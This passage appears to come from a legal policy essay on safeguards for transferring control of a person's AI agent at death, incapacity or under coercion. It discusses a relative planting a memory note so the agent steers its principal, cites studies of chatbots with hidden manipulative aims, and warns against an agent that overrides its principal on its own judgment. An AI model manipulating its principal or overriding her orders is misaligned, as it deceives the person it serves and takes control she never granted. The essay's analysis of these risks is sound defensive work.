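The time it takes to make a will gives other people a chance to notice pressure or manipulation, but software has already removed much of that delay. In *Code as Counselor*, Speirs (2025) reports that online services can produce a set of estate documents in as little as twenty minutes, and argues that they cannot detect undue influence because that takes a lawyer who watches how the client behaves. Speirs was writing about guided questionnaires, and a current AI model can hold a much fuller conversation. Even so, Burgess (2026),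 in *Trust & Will CEO Bets Big on AI Agents, Warns of Misuse*, quotes Cody Barbo, chief executive of the estate-planning company Trust & Will, who is investing heavily in AI agents, as saying "I genuinely do worry about the predatory opportunities".

A daughter could change the designated successor for her mother's AI agent in ten seconds by picking up her mother's phone, asking the agent to draft the change, and holding the screen in front of her mother's face to approve it. The confirmation code would arrive on the same phone.

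A court or an independent reviewer could easily apply the two-step method to this case. The daughter runs her mother's household and handles her passwords, so her mother relies on her. The logs show that the change replaced a designation that had stood for six years, that it came from a phone the daughter used every day, and that the wording came from the daughter's request. The daughter would then have to explain the change. Messages from before the fall, in which the importer complained about her brother and planned to replace him, would be strong evidence for the daughter because they date from when her mother did not depend on her.

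The version used in most states suits AI agents better than the Restatement's does. Someone who has controlled the principal's phone for two months also controls much of the evidence, so she should lose if she cannot persuade the reviewer.

The rule against drafters must be adapted for AI agents, since an agent that writes a designation is not a person and receives nothing. Whoever told the agent what to write should be treated as the drafter. If the agent proposes its own provider's paid service as successor, the provider is in the same position as the California lawyer in 1993, and the designation should be void.

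### What a delay does to the old successor

As a safeguard, the provider can delay every new designation by, say, 30 days. The importer then has time to reconsider a choice her daughter pressed her to make, and the daughter cannot gain control of the agent by harming her during that time. The delay works poorly if she spends the whole month in the house with her daughter, so the provider should also arrange at least one private conversation with the importer before it ends, in a place and on a device that the daughter does not control.

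Notifying the earlier successor, the brother, could help expose a manipulated change, but telling him during the delay would put his sister at risk. He knows the family, has a reason to object, and may be the only person who would think the change odd. But he would still get control of the agent if she died within the 30 days, so he would have the same motive as Elmer Palmer to kill her before the change took effect. If control is worth 100, as in the earlier example, he would gain all 100 by acting before the deadline and nothing by waiting.

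Two changes reduce this risk. First, if the importer dies or loses capacity during the delay, an independent fiduciary should hold limited authority while someone reviews the change, so that neither the brother nor the daughter takes over at once. The brother would still expect to gain 50 if he thought he had an even chance of winning the review. Second, therefore, the first notice should go to someone who cannot inherit command, such as the company's accountant, and the brother should be told only after the change has taken effect. He could still challenge it then, but his sister's death would no longer put him in charge automatically.

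The drawback is that the best-informed objector hears a month late. This delay seems acceptable because the new successor has no authority while the importer is alive and well. If the daughter were also using the agent day to day, the delay would be less acceptable, and the accountant should be able to ask for an immediate review.

Delay can also defeat a sincere change. If the importer is dying when she discovers that her brother, her named successor, has been gambling, she may not live through a 30-day wait. A certificate from an independent lawyer could shorten the wait to a day or two. Removing a successor should always be faster than replacing one. The importer should be able to remove any successor immediately, with the independent fiduciary filling the vacancy until a new designation takes effect. The daughter would then gain nothing immediately by bullying her into removing the brother.

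### Advice, records and going back

Independent advice is the strongest of the safeguards, because the principal talks alone with someone who has no stake in her answer, but it is also the most expensive. Speirs puts the usual fee for an estate plan at $500 to $2,000, though a single interview should cost less. A lawyer may still miss the pressure if the principal convincingly repeats what the daughter has coached her to say, or if the daughter is sitting just out of shot on a video call. Hiring a lawyer would be excessive for an agent that books restaurants, but the fee is small compared with a month of misdirected payments by an agent that pays forty suppliers.

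The adviser should explain what the successor could do, because many principals will think they are just naming a contact person. The adviser should tell the importer in private that her daughter could pay herself, dismiss staff by email and read eight years of correspondence, and that her brother would lose his place.

A preserved record helps because most challenges fail for lack of a witness. The provider should keep the request that led to the change, the agent's drafts, the device and login that sent it, and any earlier conversations about who should take over. It should store them where nobody using the principal's or the successor's login can delete them. If the logs show that a daughter raised the subject on fourteen evenings before her mother agreed, a reviewer has far better evidence than family gossip.

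Logs can still mislead, because the daughter can stage a cheerful conversation for the record and apply pressure where nothing is recorded. A calm request recorded after the dependence began should therefore count for less than one recorded before it. A provider should accept only a formal designation and treat anything else in the logs as evidence. For wills, the Law Commission recommends letting courts treat informal records, including electronic documents and sound recordings, as valid if they show clear and settled intentions. That rule would be humane for someone who died before signing, but applied to an agent, it could encourage relatives to search years of chat for a passing remark such as "you should take this over one day".

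If a reviewer sets a change aside, someone has to take the daughter's place. Under the California system, a carer who fails to justify a gift is treated as having died before the donor, leaving no spouse or children, and the rest of the document survives. That works badly if the daughter also chose the rest. If the document names her first and her business partner second, for example, removing only her would put the partner in charge. Returning to the last designation that nobody has successfully challenged undoes the whole change, and works even when the importer can no longer make a new designation.

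Automatic return rewards the brother for winning. It also assumes that the older designation was sound, when he may have obtained it by pressure six years earlier. If anyone raises a real doubt about the older designation, a reviewer should examine it by the same method, and the independent fiduciary should keep control until the review is finished.

### When the agent does the persuading

The pressure could come through the agent itself. The importer's daughter might add a note to its memory that her mother "wants honest reminders about how unreliable her brother is". The importer would then hear the same argument from both her daughter and the agent, and the agent would seem like an independent source.

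Experiments give some idea of how well this could work. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss financial and emotional decisions with one of three chatbots. One tried to help, another had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, 35.8 per cent of people who talked to the helpful chatbot moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3 per cent of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim. In the emotional decisions, which included conflicts with other people, the figures were 12.8 and 42.3 per cent. The chatbot with the added tactics was no more effective (59.6 and 41.5 per cent), so a relative with no expertise in manipulation could succeed just by giving a chatbot a hidden instruction.

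It is less clear how much knowing its principal well helps an agent persuade them. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personal details mattered less than how developers had trained and instructed the model. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The same methods also made the models less accurate.

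These were short conversations with strangers, mostly about politics or invented choices, using models that are now old. Choosing who will run one's company is a more serious decision, and people may resist more. But an agent that has handled someone's mail for years has had many more conversations to influence her, and she has good reason to trust it. The results are reason to treat the agent as a possible source of undue influence, though they do not show how likely it is to change someone's choice of successor.

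Legal doctrine fits this awkwardly because it assumes a wrongdoer who exploited a relationship. If the daughter planted the note, she is the wrongdoer and used the agent to carry out the manipulation. There may be no wrongdoer if the model merely drifted into agreeing with whoever talks to it most, but the importer's choice is still not her own. A transfer rule should let a reviewer set aside a designation in both cases.

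Some safeguards are simple. The agent should never raise succession on its own, except in a neutral yearly reminder with fixed wording. When the principal wants to make a change, a separate session should handle it, without access to the agent's memory or to instructions added by anyone else. That session should explain the options without recommending anyone. This would keep a note planted in the agent's memory from influencing the final conversation, but it wouldn't undo months of earlier remarks, so the record should also show who edited the memory and when.

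### Sincere gifts to carers

People often have excellent reasons to leave gifts to those who care for them, and a presumption against such gifts can block them. In 2006, the Supreme Court of California held that the earlier carer statute covered friends who gave care out of kindness as well as paid staff. Chief Justice Ronald George agreed with the result but suggested that the legislature reconsider the rule. The Law Revision Commission later cited a woman who had been someone's close friend for 30 years before caring for her, and recommended limiting the rule to people who provide care as an occupation.

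The commission also objected to how the old statute treated disabled people. The law applied equally to an 80-year-old with early dementia and a 20-year-old with a spinal injury, although the 20-year-old might manage perfectly well. The commission proposed asking whether the particular person could meet their own needs, manage money or resist pressure. It also thought carers should be able to rebut the presumption on the ordinary balance of probabilities, because the facts that trigger it prove so little. The current section 21380 still requires clear and convincing evidence.

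A presumption of pressure can disqualify many innocent carers even when it works fairly well. Suppose 100 people name their carer, ten of them under pressure. A strict presumption disqualifies the carer in nine of those ten cases, but also in 20 of the 90 sincere ones, because the carer can't prove what happened in private. On these invented figures, 20 of the 29 disqualified carers did nothing wrong.

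An honest carer who loses control of the agent can still inherit the house, but the agent then answers to someone other than the person the principal trusted and chose. The ordinary standard of proof is therefore better than California's, and the reviewer should require suspicious circumstances beyond the fact that the chosen person cared for the principal.

Applying the delay, the private conversation and the record to every principal also avoids singling anyone out by age or diagnosis. A healthy 35-year-old would wait the same 30 days. The same rules can still be harder on some people than others. Someone who cannot hold a phone needs another person to operate it, so every change she makes will come from a device that someone else controls. She should be able to choose a helper who gains nothing from the designation, and the provider should offer her a private call or a home visit. Using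 that help should never count as a suspicious circumstance.

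## Orders given under threat

A rule that deals only with death does not cover orders given under threat. An heir who wants control of the importer's agent has to wait for her death, cause it, or get her to name him. A robber who wants one large payment can instead enter her house at night, threaten her grandson with a knife and tell her what to type. Because she is alive, has full capacity and is using her own phone, the agent will make the payment unless someone has planned for such threats.

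Under the earlier formula, a robber often does better by coercing the principal than by killing them. He doesn't need a place in the line of succession, and he risks a lighter sentence. If the agent can send money beyond recovery within minutes, U is almost as large as A, as it was for the business rival. Relatives can also use coercion over longer periods. A son who controls his mother's meals and medicine, for example, could dictate her orders for years.

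### Attacks on people who hold cryptocurrency

Nobody appears to have counted coerced orders to AI agents. The closest evidence concerns cryptocurrency, where whoever has the secret key can move the money. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that no bank is involved, so an attacker only has to force the owner to make a transfer. People in the industry call such attacks "wrench attacks", after a cartoon whose characters threaten the owner with a $5 wrench instead of hacking.

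The security company CertiK counted 72 attacks worldwide in 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024 (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). It counted another 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025 (*Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks*, 2026), and the whole increase came before April.

CertiK counts only public incidents that it can verify from sources such as court documents, police statements or reliable press reports, so it misses victims who stay silent and cases that the police file as ordinary robberies. In France, CertiK verified 33 attacks in the first half of 2026, while the interior minister reported 77.

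Estimates of the money involved vary even more. CertiK's total of $124 million for those six months includes ransoms that nobody paid and funds that the authorities froze or recovered. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counts only what the attackers obtained. Its figures are $58 million for 2025 and just over $30 million for the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Nobody can calculate any one owner's risk from these counts, because nobody knows how many people hold enough to attract an attack.

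The peer-reviewed study *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) drew on press reports of 105 attacks and interviews with ten people, six of whom were victims or closely connected to one. The attackers succeeded in 70 of the press cases and failed in 29. The interviewees described 11 attacks, only two of which victims had reported to the police. Experience with security did not visibly protect victims.

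The study also suggests that press reports understate attacks by people the victim knows. Friends, relatives, partners or business associates took part in 5 of the 11 attacks described in interviews, but only 11 of the 105 reported in the press. The interview sample is tiny, and many victims refused to take part. Still, the difference makes sense, because a victim robbed by a former partner has more reason to keep quiet than one robbed by a stranger.

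An attacker could get more from an agent than from a wallet. He could ask the agent what else the importer owns, have it email her customer list to a competitor, or make her name him as successor. But banks can sometimes reverse an agent's payments, and an agent that knows its principal well might notice that something is wrong.

### Limits on a single order

The importer could tell the provider that her agent may send new recipients no more than $2,000 a day. An attacker who knows about the limit will split a large payment into small ones, so the limit has to cover the day's total. He will then order her to raise it, so an increase should take a week to take effect, while a decrease should apply at once.

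The captor could then stay until the next day. If another day in the house costs him the equivalent of $1,000 in risk and trouble (an invented figure), a spending allowance that refills at midnight pays him $1,000 a day to keep the principal captive. Once a large part of the allowance has gone to new recipients, it should refill only after somebody has checked on her in private.

An attacker could also pose as a supplier and get onto the principal's list of approved recipients months before threatening her, so each new supplier should start with its own low spending limit. Spending limits don't protect trade secrets, so the agent also needs a separate rule about what it may disclose.

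### Delays on orders that nobody can undo

In two of the press cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied, the victims sent the money through exchanges that held transfers for 24 hours. The victims raised the alarm in time, and the exchanges stopped the payments. The same delay should apply when an agent is told to make large payments, delete records or release secrets.

An attacker who expects a delay can hold the victim until it ends. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, model a kidnapper who decides each day whether to take the ransom on offer or wait for a larger one, at the risk that the police catch him or that the hostage escapes or dies. In a simplified version, if the kidnapper has a chance q of avoiding these outcomes each day, a delay of n days reduces the ransom's expected value to qⁿ times the original.

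Delays work much better against a home invasion than against organised kidnappers. If the prize is $100,000, a burglar in a suburban house, with neighbours and a school that expects the grandson, might have a q of 0.9. His expected gain would be $90,000 after a delay of one day, about $48,000 after a week and about $4,000 after 30 days. A gang with a hideout in the mountains might have a q of 0.99, and its expected gain after 30 days would still be about $74,000. (Both values of q are invented.) In Italy, kidnappings lasted 99 days on average in the 1980s, according to *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), whose title refers to the Calabrian mafia.

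The attacker could instead leave and threaten to come back for the grandson if she cancels the payment. Someone else must then be able to cancel it, and the cancellation notice should not reveal who did.

### A second approver somewhere else

CertiK recommends requiring approval from people in different places, a form of threshold control. Ordekian and colleagues add that a victim can then credibly tell her attacker that she cannot move the money alone.

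An attacker can respond by putting pressure on the approver. If the approver is the importer's brother, a photograph of her tied to a chair will probably be enough to make him approve. By early 2026, criminals targeted relatives or acquaintances instead of the owner in 25 to 30 per cent of the cases Chainalysis recorded, up from almost none in 2021. In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. His family reportedly paid 3 million, and the authorities later recovered most of it.

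An approver with no personal tie to the importer, such as a trust company's duty desk, is harder to frighten. But phoning her to confirm an order proves little if the attacker is listening. For the largest orders, the approver should require her to come to an office and talk to someone alone.

### A covert distress signal

The importer could also agree on a harmless-looking phrase that she can include in an order to warn the agent that someone is threatening her. An attacker who knows about such phrases will demand both the normal wording and the distress wording, and may hurt her until he believes her answer. The agent's visible response must therefore be the same for both.

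A duress signal is hard to hide from the person making the threat if payments normally arrive at once, because his accomplice will notice that no money has come. It is much easier to hide if every large order shows the same "pending" message for a day, so the signal and the delay work best together.

Ordekian and colleagues suggest that wallet software could even produce a false proof that the wallet is empty. This might save the first victims who use it. But once attackers know that false proofs exist, they have less reason to believe a victim who really has nothing left, and may keep hurting her.

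### Promising to refuse

All four defences let an agent disobey its principal's apparent wishes to make coercion less rewarding. The strongest version is a public commitment that the agent will never carry out certain orders under threat. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain why an advanced AI might choose this for itself. If blackmailers can influence it by threatening something it values, it gains by changing its own goals so that giving in would be extremely bad by those goals. This removes the incentive to blackmail it, but only if blackmailers can observe the change and believe it.

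A provider can make a simpler commitment by building a system in which nobody, including the principal and the provider's own staff, can shorten the delay on a large transfer. This is more credible than a promise to resist threats. But attackers have to know about the delay before they choose a victim, and recent figures give reason to doubt that they will. The share of attempts that ended in a payment fell from 67 per cent in 2024 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, yet attacks in France more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the falling success rate to cruder and less selective attackers. CertiK notes that organisers can hire young men to take the risk, so the person who expects to gain may not be the one who faces punishment.

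The commitment to refuse is worst for someone an attacker already holds. Before any attack, the importer may sincerely want her agent to refuse. Once an attacker has a knife at her grandson's throat, she will want it to pay. She may be right both times, because refusal lowers the number of attacks but may make each one more dangerous. Hostages died in 79 of the 654 Italian kidnappings in Barbieri and Mete's data, or about 12 per cent. If a policy of refusal cut 100 such kidnappings to 50, it would save lives only if the death rate stayed below 24 per cent.

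### Italy freezes the families' money

Italy tried this policy nationally. A law of March 1991 provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives so that they could not pay ransoms. Magistrates had sometimes done this before at their own discretion. According to Detotto and colleagues, the law made the freeze mandatory and restricted kidnap insurance.

Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared after the law, but most of the fall came before it. Barbieri and Mete count an average of 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and only about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. They treat the freeze as one influence among several, along with drug trade profits, police conduct and growing political pressure to protect hostages.

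The evidence is mixed on whether the law affected how long victims spent in captivity. Detotto and colleagues studied 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, and found no significant effect in their main estimate. When they allowed for kidnappings getting longer over the years, captivity under the law was about three times as likely to end at any given moment as the trend implied. Only about 17 of the cases came after the law. Some of these lasted a few days at most, while the others averaged about 200 days. One plausible explanation is that some families paid before the authorities could act, while others had to collect money secretly from friends.

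The study leaves out victims who died and any kidnapping that a family hid from the police. The second omission matters because the law gave families a reason to hide kidnappings. A critic recalled in VareseNews (2007) that he had warned, before the law took effect, that it would lead to unreported "lightning" kidnappings. He also argued that investigators had often used negotiations and payments to free the hostage and then arrest the kidnappers.

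Other critics objected on moral grounds. Campus, Caruso and colleagues (1996), in *Modifica alle misure in materia di sequestri di persona*, a bill to amend the law, cited a former anti-mafia prosecutor in Sardinia who had called the freeze absurd and uncivilised. Manconi (1997) opened a second bill, *Norme in materia di blocco dei beni delle vittime dei sequestri*, with a passage on whether the law was just or lacked pity. The state was also prosecuting the people families sent to negotiate.

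*Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that kidnapping victims in Italy died more often after the country raised the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed after Italy raised the penalty for murder too. An attacker should always have something to lose by killing, so an agent's hold on suspicious orders must continue if the principal dies. If her death released the money, the hold would give the attacker a reason to kill her.

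Families in Italy could borrow money from friends, and so could the importer's family. Her agent's commitment to refuse orders given under threat would therefore protect her customer list better than her savings. To leave her something to hand over, the agent could always pay a modest sum immediately, small enough to attract few attackers but large enough to get one to leave the house. It would refuse only above that sum.

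### When the agent suspects a threat

Suppose the importer has given no signal, but at three in the morning she orders the agent to send most of her savings to a stranger. The agent could comply, delay, call for help or pretend to comply.

An agent's suspicion that an order was given under threat will usually be wrong. If ten in a million large orders are coerced, a detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real. These figures are invented, but coercion is rare enough that with any realistic figures most alarms would still be false. The agent's response to suspicion alone therefore has to be one that innocent customers can put up with.

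A delay meets this test, especially if it already applies to every large order, but sending armed police does not. Even when the threat is real, a rescue can go badly. When kidnappers held Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, an Italian magistrate arranged an ambush at a ransom payment around Christmas 1989. Officers from another force, who knew nothing of the plan, arrived when they heard shooting. The ambush caught one kidnapper, but Casella stayed captive until he freed himself more than a month later. The agent should alert the police only if the principal uses her distress signal or if another clear condition she agreed to beforehand is met. Otherwise it should contact a person she has chosen, who can find out more discreetly.

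Pretending to comply is the riskiest choice if the agent is wrong about the threat. An importer who sees a false confirmation may believe she has paid her staff or bought a warehouse. The agent should show false information only after she has used the duress signal, and only if she approved this in advance. In every other case, it should show "pending", which is true and gives an attacker no useful information.

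A more serious danger is an agent that overrides its principal whenever it judges that she is not free. Almost everyone acts under some pressure, from debts, bosses or sick parents, and the law of undue influence shows that even courts struggle to decide when pressure has replaced a person's will. Such an agent would in effect become her guardian without anyone having appointed it. Her brother could also lock her out of her own company by planting messages that made her look like a hostage.

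Wrongly treating an order as coerced could harm the person who gave it as well as inconvenience them. A woman escaping a violent husband may empty her account in the middle of the night, from a new phone, and send the money to someone the agent has no record of. To the agent, this looks just like an order given under threat. If it stops the payment and alerts her emergency contact, who may be her husband, it helps him keep her from leaving.

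The agent should therefore have only narrow power to act on suspicion. It may delay the kinds of orders the principal has listed in advance, for a fixed time, and it may ask for a private check. It may not cancel her orders on its own judgment, choose new instructions for her or pass authority to anyone else. She should always have access to enough money to live away from home for a few weeks, and she should be able to end the hold by visiting an independent checker who tells nobody in her family. If she does not appear, the order stays on hold, but nobody may treat her absence alone as proof of incapacity. Otherwise, a successor could gain control by keeping her from the appointment.

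## Proving death or incapacity without inviting fraud or force

An agent is transferred when its principal dies or is found to have lost capacity. Software cannot observe either event and has to act on somebody's report, so whoever controls the report also controls when the transfer happens.

Hu and Fangting describe three ways to attack a death trigger in their invented inheritance standard for Ethereum, a blockchain. The paper is design fiction, and nobody has built the system. The authors played designers against attackers in turns, with large language models helping on both sides. The designers begin with an agent that earns money for whoever holds its key. The attackers simply wait for the owner to die, and the agent goes on trading. The designers then add a death registry that passes the agent to a named heir, and the attackers turn on the registry:

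- In a false death, they forge certificates or bribe witnesses to declare a living principal dead.
- In a concealed death, they block the reports, so that a dead principal's agent keeps working for whoever has her keys.
- In an induced death, they kill the principal to set off the transfer.

In one hypothetical case, attackers buy three witness statements "for the price of a used car" and use them to have a living woman declared dead. Her agents have a new owner the next day, and she finds out the day after that.

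### Making a false report expensive

To guard against false reports, the designers require several independent witnesses to confirm the death. Each puts up a stake, which is money the witness can lose if the report is false. The supposedly dead person then has a fixed period, called a challenge window, to cancel the report by proving that she is alive. A time lock also delays the transfer, which leaves time to contest a theft. Hu and Fangting note that ERC-7878, a draft standard for passing on digital tokens, already includes an announced obituary and a waiting period.

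In their companion design, Hu and Long let anyone file a death claim by posting a bond, and they shorten the challenge window when the evidence is stronger. An authenticated sign of life from the principal cancels the claim, and the claimant loses the bond.

Suppose an attacker would gain $200,000 by taking over the furniture importer's agent and has to risk $30,000 in stakes. If p is the chance that she fails to object in time, a false report pays when

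200,000p > 30,000(1 − p)

On these invented figures, the attack is profitable once p exceeds about 13 per cent. An importer who reads her messages every day is fairly safe, but the attacker can choose when to file. A daughter who knows the date of her mother's operation can file the claim that morning, and a thief could hide the importer's phone. If either raises p to 0.9, the expected gain is $177,000.

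The system's weakness is that it treats silence as death. Prost makes the same criticism of the dead man's switch, a device that releases an inheritance after a period without contact. A short period can release the estate of someone who is travelling or in hospital, while a long one delays every genuine succession. Prost's own design requires both silence and confirmation of the death by one of the custodians who keep the glass discs. If no custodian confirms it, the claim lapses, even if the owner never saw it, and the witnesses get their deposits back, less a fee.

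An attacker could still succeed if he had access to a disc while the owner was unconscious. He could also bribe the people who run the blockchain to ignore her proof of life until the deadline passed. Prost recommends a window of several weeks, because such a bribe costs more the longer it has to last.

### Why a real killing passes every check

These defences would not have stopped Elmer Palmer. If the importer has really died, honest witnesses confirm it and keep their stakes, nobody sends a proof of life, and the time lock runs out. The checks therefore lower s in the earlier formula, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for a false report but not for a murder. Hu and Long concede that "a treasury payable on death is structurally a bounty on a life".

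The delay helps a little, because it lowers U and may raise d while the police investigate. But a killer who escapes suspicion still receives all of A when the window closes.

The ordinary delay before a provider releases control of an agent should be the same for every death, whatever the death certificate says. American certificates record whether a death was natural, an accident, a suicide or a homicide, or whether the cause is still under investigation. A provider should wait while an investigation is open, but a quick release after every "natural" death would reward a murderer who made the killing look natural.

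### Concealing a death

A rule that lets any sign of life cancel a claim protects the living, but it also helps people who want to hide a death. Whoever has the importer's phone after she dies can cancel one claim after another. Prost found the same problem in his own protocol, where a thief with the owner's proof-of-life key can block the succession and collect the witnesses' deposits. An owner can also give the key to an accomplice. Prost says no design prevents this because neither a secret nor an object can prove who is holding it.

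An AI agent makes it easier to conceal a death. The importer's agent has years of her letters to imitate, and if it handles her mail, it may answer a routine "are you still there?" message without anyone intending to deceive. If her daughter was receiving a yearly payment for as long as her mother lived, she would have a reason not to correct that reply.

A sign of life should therefore count for more when it is harder to fake. A login or a message from the importer's phone could pause a claim for a week, because a false one would do little harm. To end the claim, she should appear before somebody independent, such as a notary, or receive a home visit if she cannot travel. This is a nuisance for a living person, but if a login or message were enough, someone who stole her phone could postpone the transfer forever.

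A death can be challenged only after someone reports it. To detect unreported deaths among principals whose agents have large powers, the provider could require a similar meeting once a year or check the civil register.

### When the register is wrong

Governments have dealt with mistaken death reports for much longer than software companies have, and some identity systems tie a death report to a named person so that a false one can be traced. MOSIP, an open-source platform for building national identity systems, receives death records from the civil registration authority, which authenticates the informant before asking MOSIP to mark anyone as dead. India's separate Aadhaar system works similarly. According to Deccan Herald, a relative who reports a death online must log in under their own identity and give the death registration number, and officials validate the report before they deactivate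 the dead person's Aadhaar number.

Some records will still be wrong. MOSIP's *Exceptional Scenarios* lists data entry errors, mistaken identity, war, displacement and disaster among the causes. If the state records a living person as dead, she can lose her pension, her property and all access to essential services.

MOSIP's *Reversal of Death Declaration* explains how to correct a mistaken death record. The civil registry submits a request from an authenticated informant, and the platform checks that it meets the country's time limit. An official then compares the new evidence with the original death report and decides whether to reverse the declaration. Until then, the person stays marked as dead. A late request must go through a grievance procedure or the courts. One version of the documentation suggests a limit of one to two years, because people sometimes reappear long after a war or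 a disaster.

The platform's designers considered automatic reversal and called it "very risky", since it could mark dead people as living without legal confirmation. Hu and Long's rule, under which any authenticated sign of life ends a claim at once, is consistent with this concern because it applies before a transfer, when cancelling a claim leaves the agent where it was. After a transfer, an impostor posing as the principal could take the agent from the rightful successor, so an official should review the evidence that the principal is alive.

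The delay in MOSIP's procedure would be worse for an agent, because the successor could be spending the importer's money while the official considers whether the importer exists. A credible request for reversal should therefore suspend the successor's larger powers immediately. The provider would also have to learn of the correction, but Flanagan and colleagues found that companies have no standard way to receive or withdraw notice of a death.

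### Losing capacity by degrees

Incapacity is harder to prove than death because it comes in degrees and can end. An importer with early dementia may still know whom she trusts to run her company but be unable to follow a freight contract. Someone who has a stroke may be unable to speak in March and be back at work in May.

The law offers three main ways for someone else to act for her:

| Arrangement | Who decides that she has lost capacity | Main danger |
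|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney that starts at once | Nobody needs to | The human agent misuses it while she is well |
| Power of attorney that starts on incapacity | A person she named or, failing that, usually one doctor | A mistaken or dishonest certificate |
| Guardianship | A court | An unnecessary or hostile case removes her rights |

Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model act that states adapt, a power of attorney takes effect when the principal signs it unless the document provides otherwise. The importer's daughter could therefore pay the staff on the morning of the stroke without proving that her mother was incapacitated. She would also have little reason to fake her mother's incapacity, because a certificate would give her no new powers. Real incapacity would only free her from supervision, since her mother could no longer notice what she was doing.

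A power of attorney that takes effect only when the importer becomes incapacitated protects her while she is well, but it makes a certificate of incapacity valuable to anyone who would gain control of her agent. She can choose who will issue the certificate. If she chooses nobody, or the person she chose refuses, the model act accepts a finding by one physician or licensed psychologist that she cannot manage her property or business. A single finding is weak protection against fraud or force when the agent pays forty suppliers.

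Guardianship requires more evidence. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2015), a Florida court appoints three examiners, at least one of them a physician, and has up to 34 days to hold a hearing, or longer for good cause. The court may not appoint a guardian if a less drastic arrangement, such as a power of attorney, would be enough.

Even this careful procedure could give examiners a financial reason to find a person incapacitated. If the court found incapacity, the examiners' fees could come out of that person's property. If it dismissed a petition brought in good faith, the statute made nobody responsible for paying them. The legislature corrected this in 2015 by having the state pay after a dismissal, so that examiners would have no "incentive to find incompetency". Anyone who assesses the principal of an AI agent should receive the same fee whatever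 they conclude.

### Florida's automatic suspension

Florida also had to decide what happens to a power of attorney while a court is considering whether the principal has lost capacity. The human agent who holds the power may be exploiting her, or he may be the person she chose to protect her from the petitioner.

Florida Statutes' *Termination or suspension of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2023) suspends a power of attorney as soon as anyone starts incapacity proceedings. The suspension lasts until the petition fails or the court allows the human agent to continue. In an emergency, the human agent can ask the court for permission to act, and he keeps any authority over health care unless the court orders otherwise. Anything he does in good faith before he learns of the suspension still binds the principal.

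Automatic suspension lets a hostile petitioner quickly remove a human agent by filing a case, without having to win it. An early version of the 2015 bill would have repealed the automatic suspension, according to the Florida House of Representatives, but the final law only narrowed it. If the human agent is the principal's parent, spouse, child or grandchild, the petitioner must also file a sworn motion alleging specific facts, such as that the relative has abused the power or ignored the principal's known wishes. The relative's power still stops when the petitioner files the motion, before a judge has heard the other side. A relative who gets the suspension lifted may recover legal costs if the petitioner acted in bad faith.

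The exception protects only close family. If the importer had given the power to her brother, her accountant or a trust company, her daughter could suspend it just by filing a petition. Florida's rule is therefore hardest on the independent people who would be the safest holders of authority over an agent.

The model act takes the opposite approach and lets the human agent's authority continue after a court appoints someone to manage the principal's property, until the court limits or ends it. A bill before the South Dakota Legislature used the same wording. This respects the principal's choice but leaves an abuser in place for longer. A more recent Florida rule reduces the chance of surprise on either side by requiring petitioners to tell the court about any alternatives to guardianship they know of, including powers of attorney (Florida Supreme Court, 2020).

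A petition over control of an AI agent should restrict the successor without benefiting the petitioner. If the daughter challenges her uncle's authority, his larger orders could require an independent fiduciary's approval for a week or two, until someone hears both sides. She would gain no control by filing, and he could still pay the staff.

### Sumner Redstone's capacity

In 2016, control of two American media companies, Viacom and CBS, came to depend on the mental state of Sumner Redstone, who was 93. He held 80 per cent of the votes in both through his cinema company, National Amusements. Philippe Dauman, Viacom's chief executive, had told a conference in December 2015 that when Redstone died or lost legal capacity, seven trustees, including Dauman, would vote his shares by majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Viacom CEO Philippe Dauman explains Sumner Redstone succession planning*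 (2015).

According to *Here's What's Really Going on Inside the Fractious Battle for Viacom* (Elkind and Jones, 2016), Redstone's trust required either a court finding of incapacity or a statement signed by three doctors that he could not manage his affairs competently. A majority of the other five directors of National Amusements had to start the process, and those five included Dauman and Redstone's daughter Shari, who were competing for control. Redstone could replace the trustees until he was found incapacitated, but after that nobody could remove them, so the date of any finding mattered too.

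Dauman's account of Redstone's health changed after his position changed. Manuela Herzer, a former companion, sued after Redstone removed her as his medical decision-maker. Dauman swore in that case that he had found Redstone "engaged, attentive, and opinionated as ever". Herzer's expert, a geriatric psychiatrist, concluded that Redstone had dementia. CNNMoney's *Sumner Redstone competency case tossed out by judge* (2016) reports that the judge dismissed her case on 9 May because the law presumes capacity and the expert had not shown that Redstone was unable to make this particular change.

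Eleven days later Redstone removed Dauman and another director, George Abrams, from the trust. Dauman sued, now claiming that Redstone could not "participate in meaningful conversation" and accusing Shari of isolating and manipulating her father. The evidence on the other side was hardly neutral either. Fortune (2016) reported that Redstone's spokesman had released the findings of a psychiatrist who examined Redstone twice that month, found only mild impairment and judged him capable of removing Dauman.

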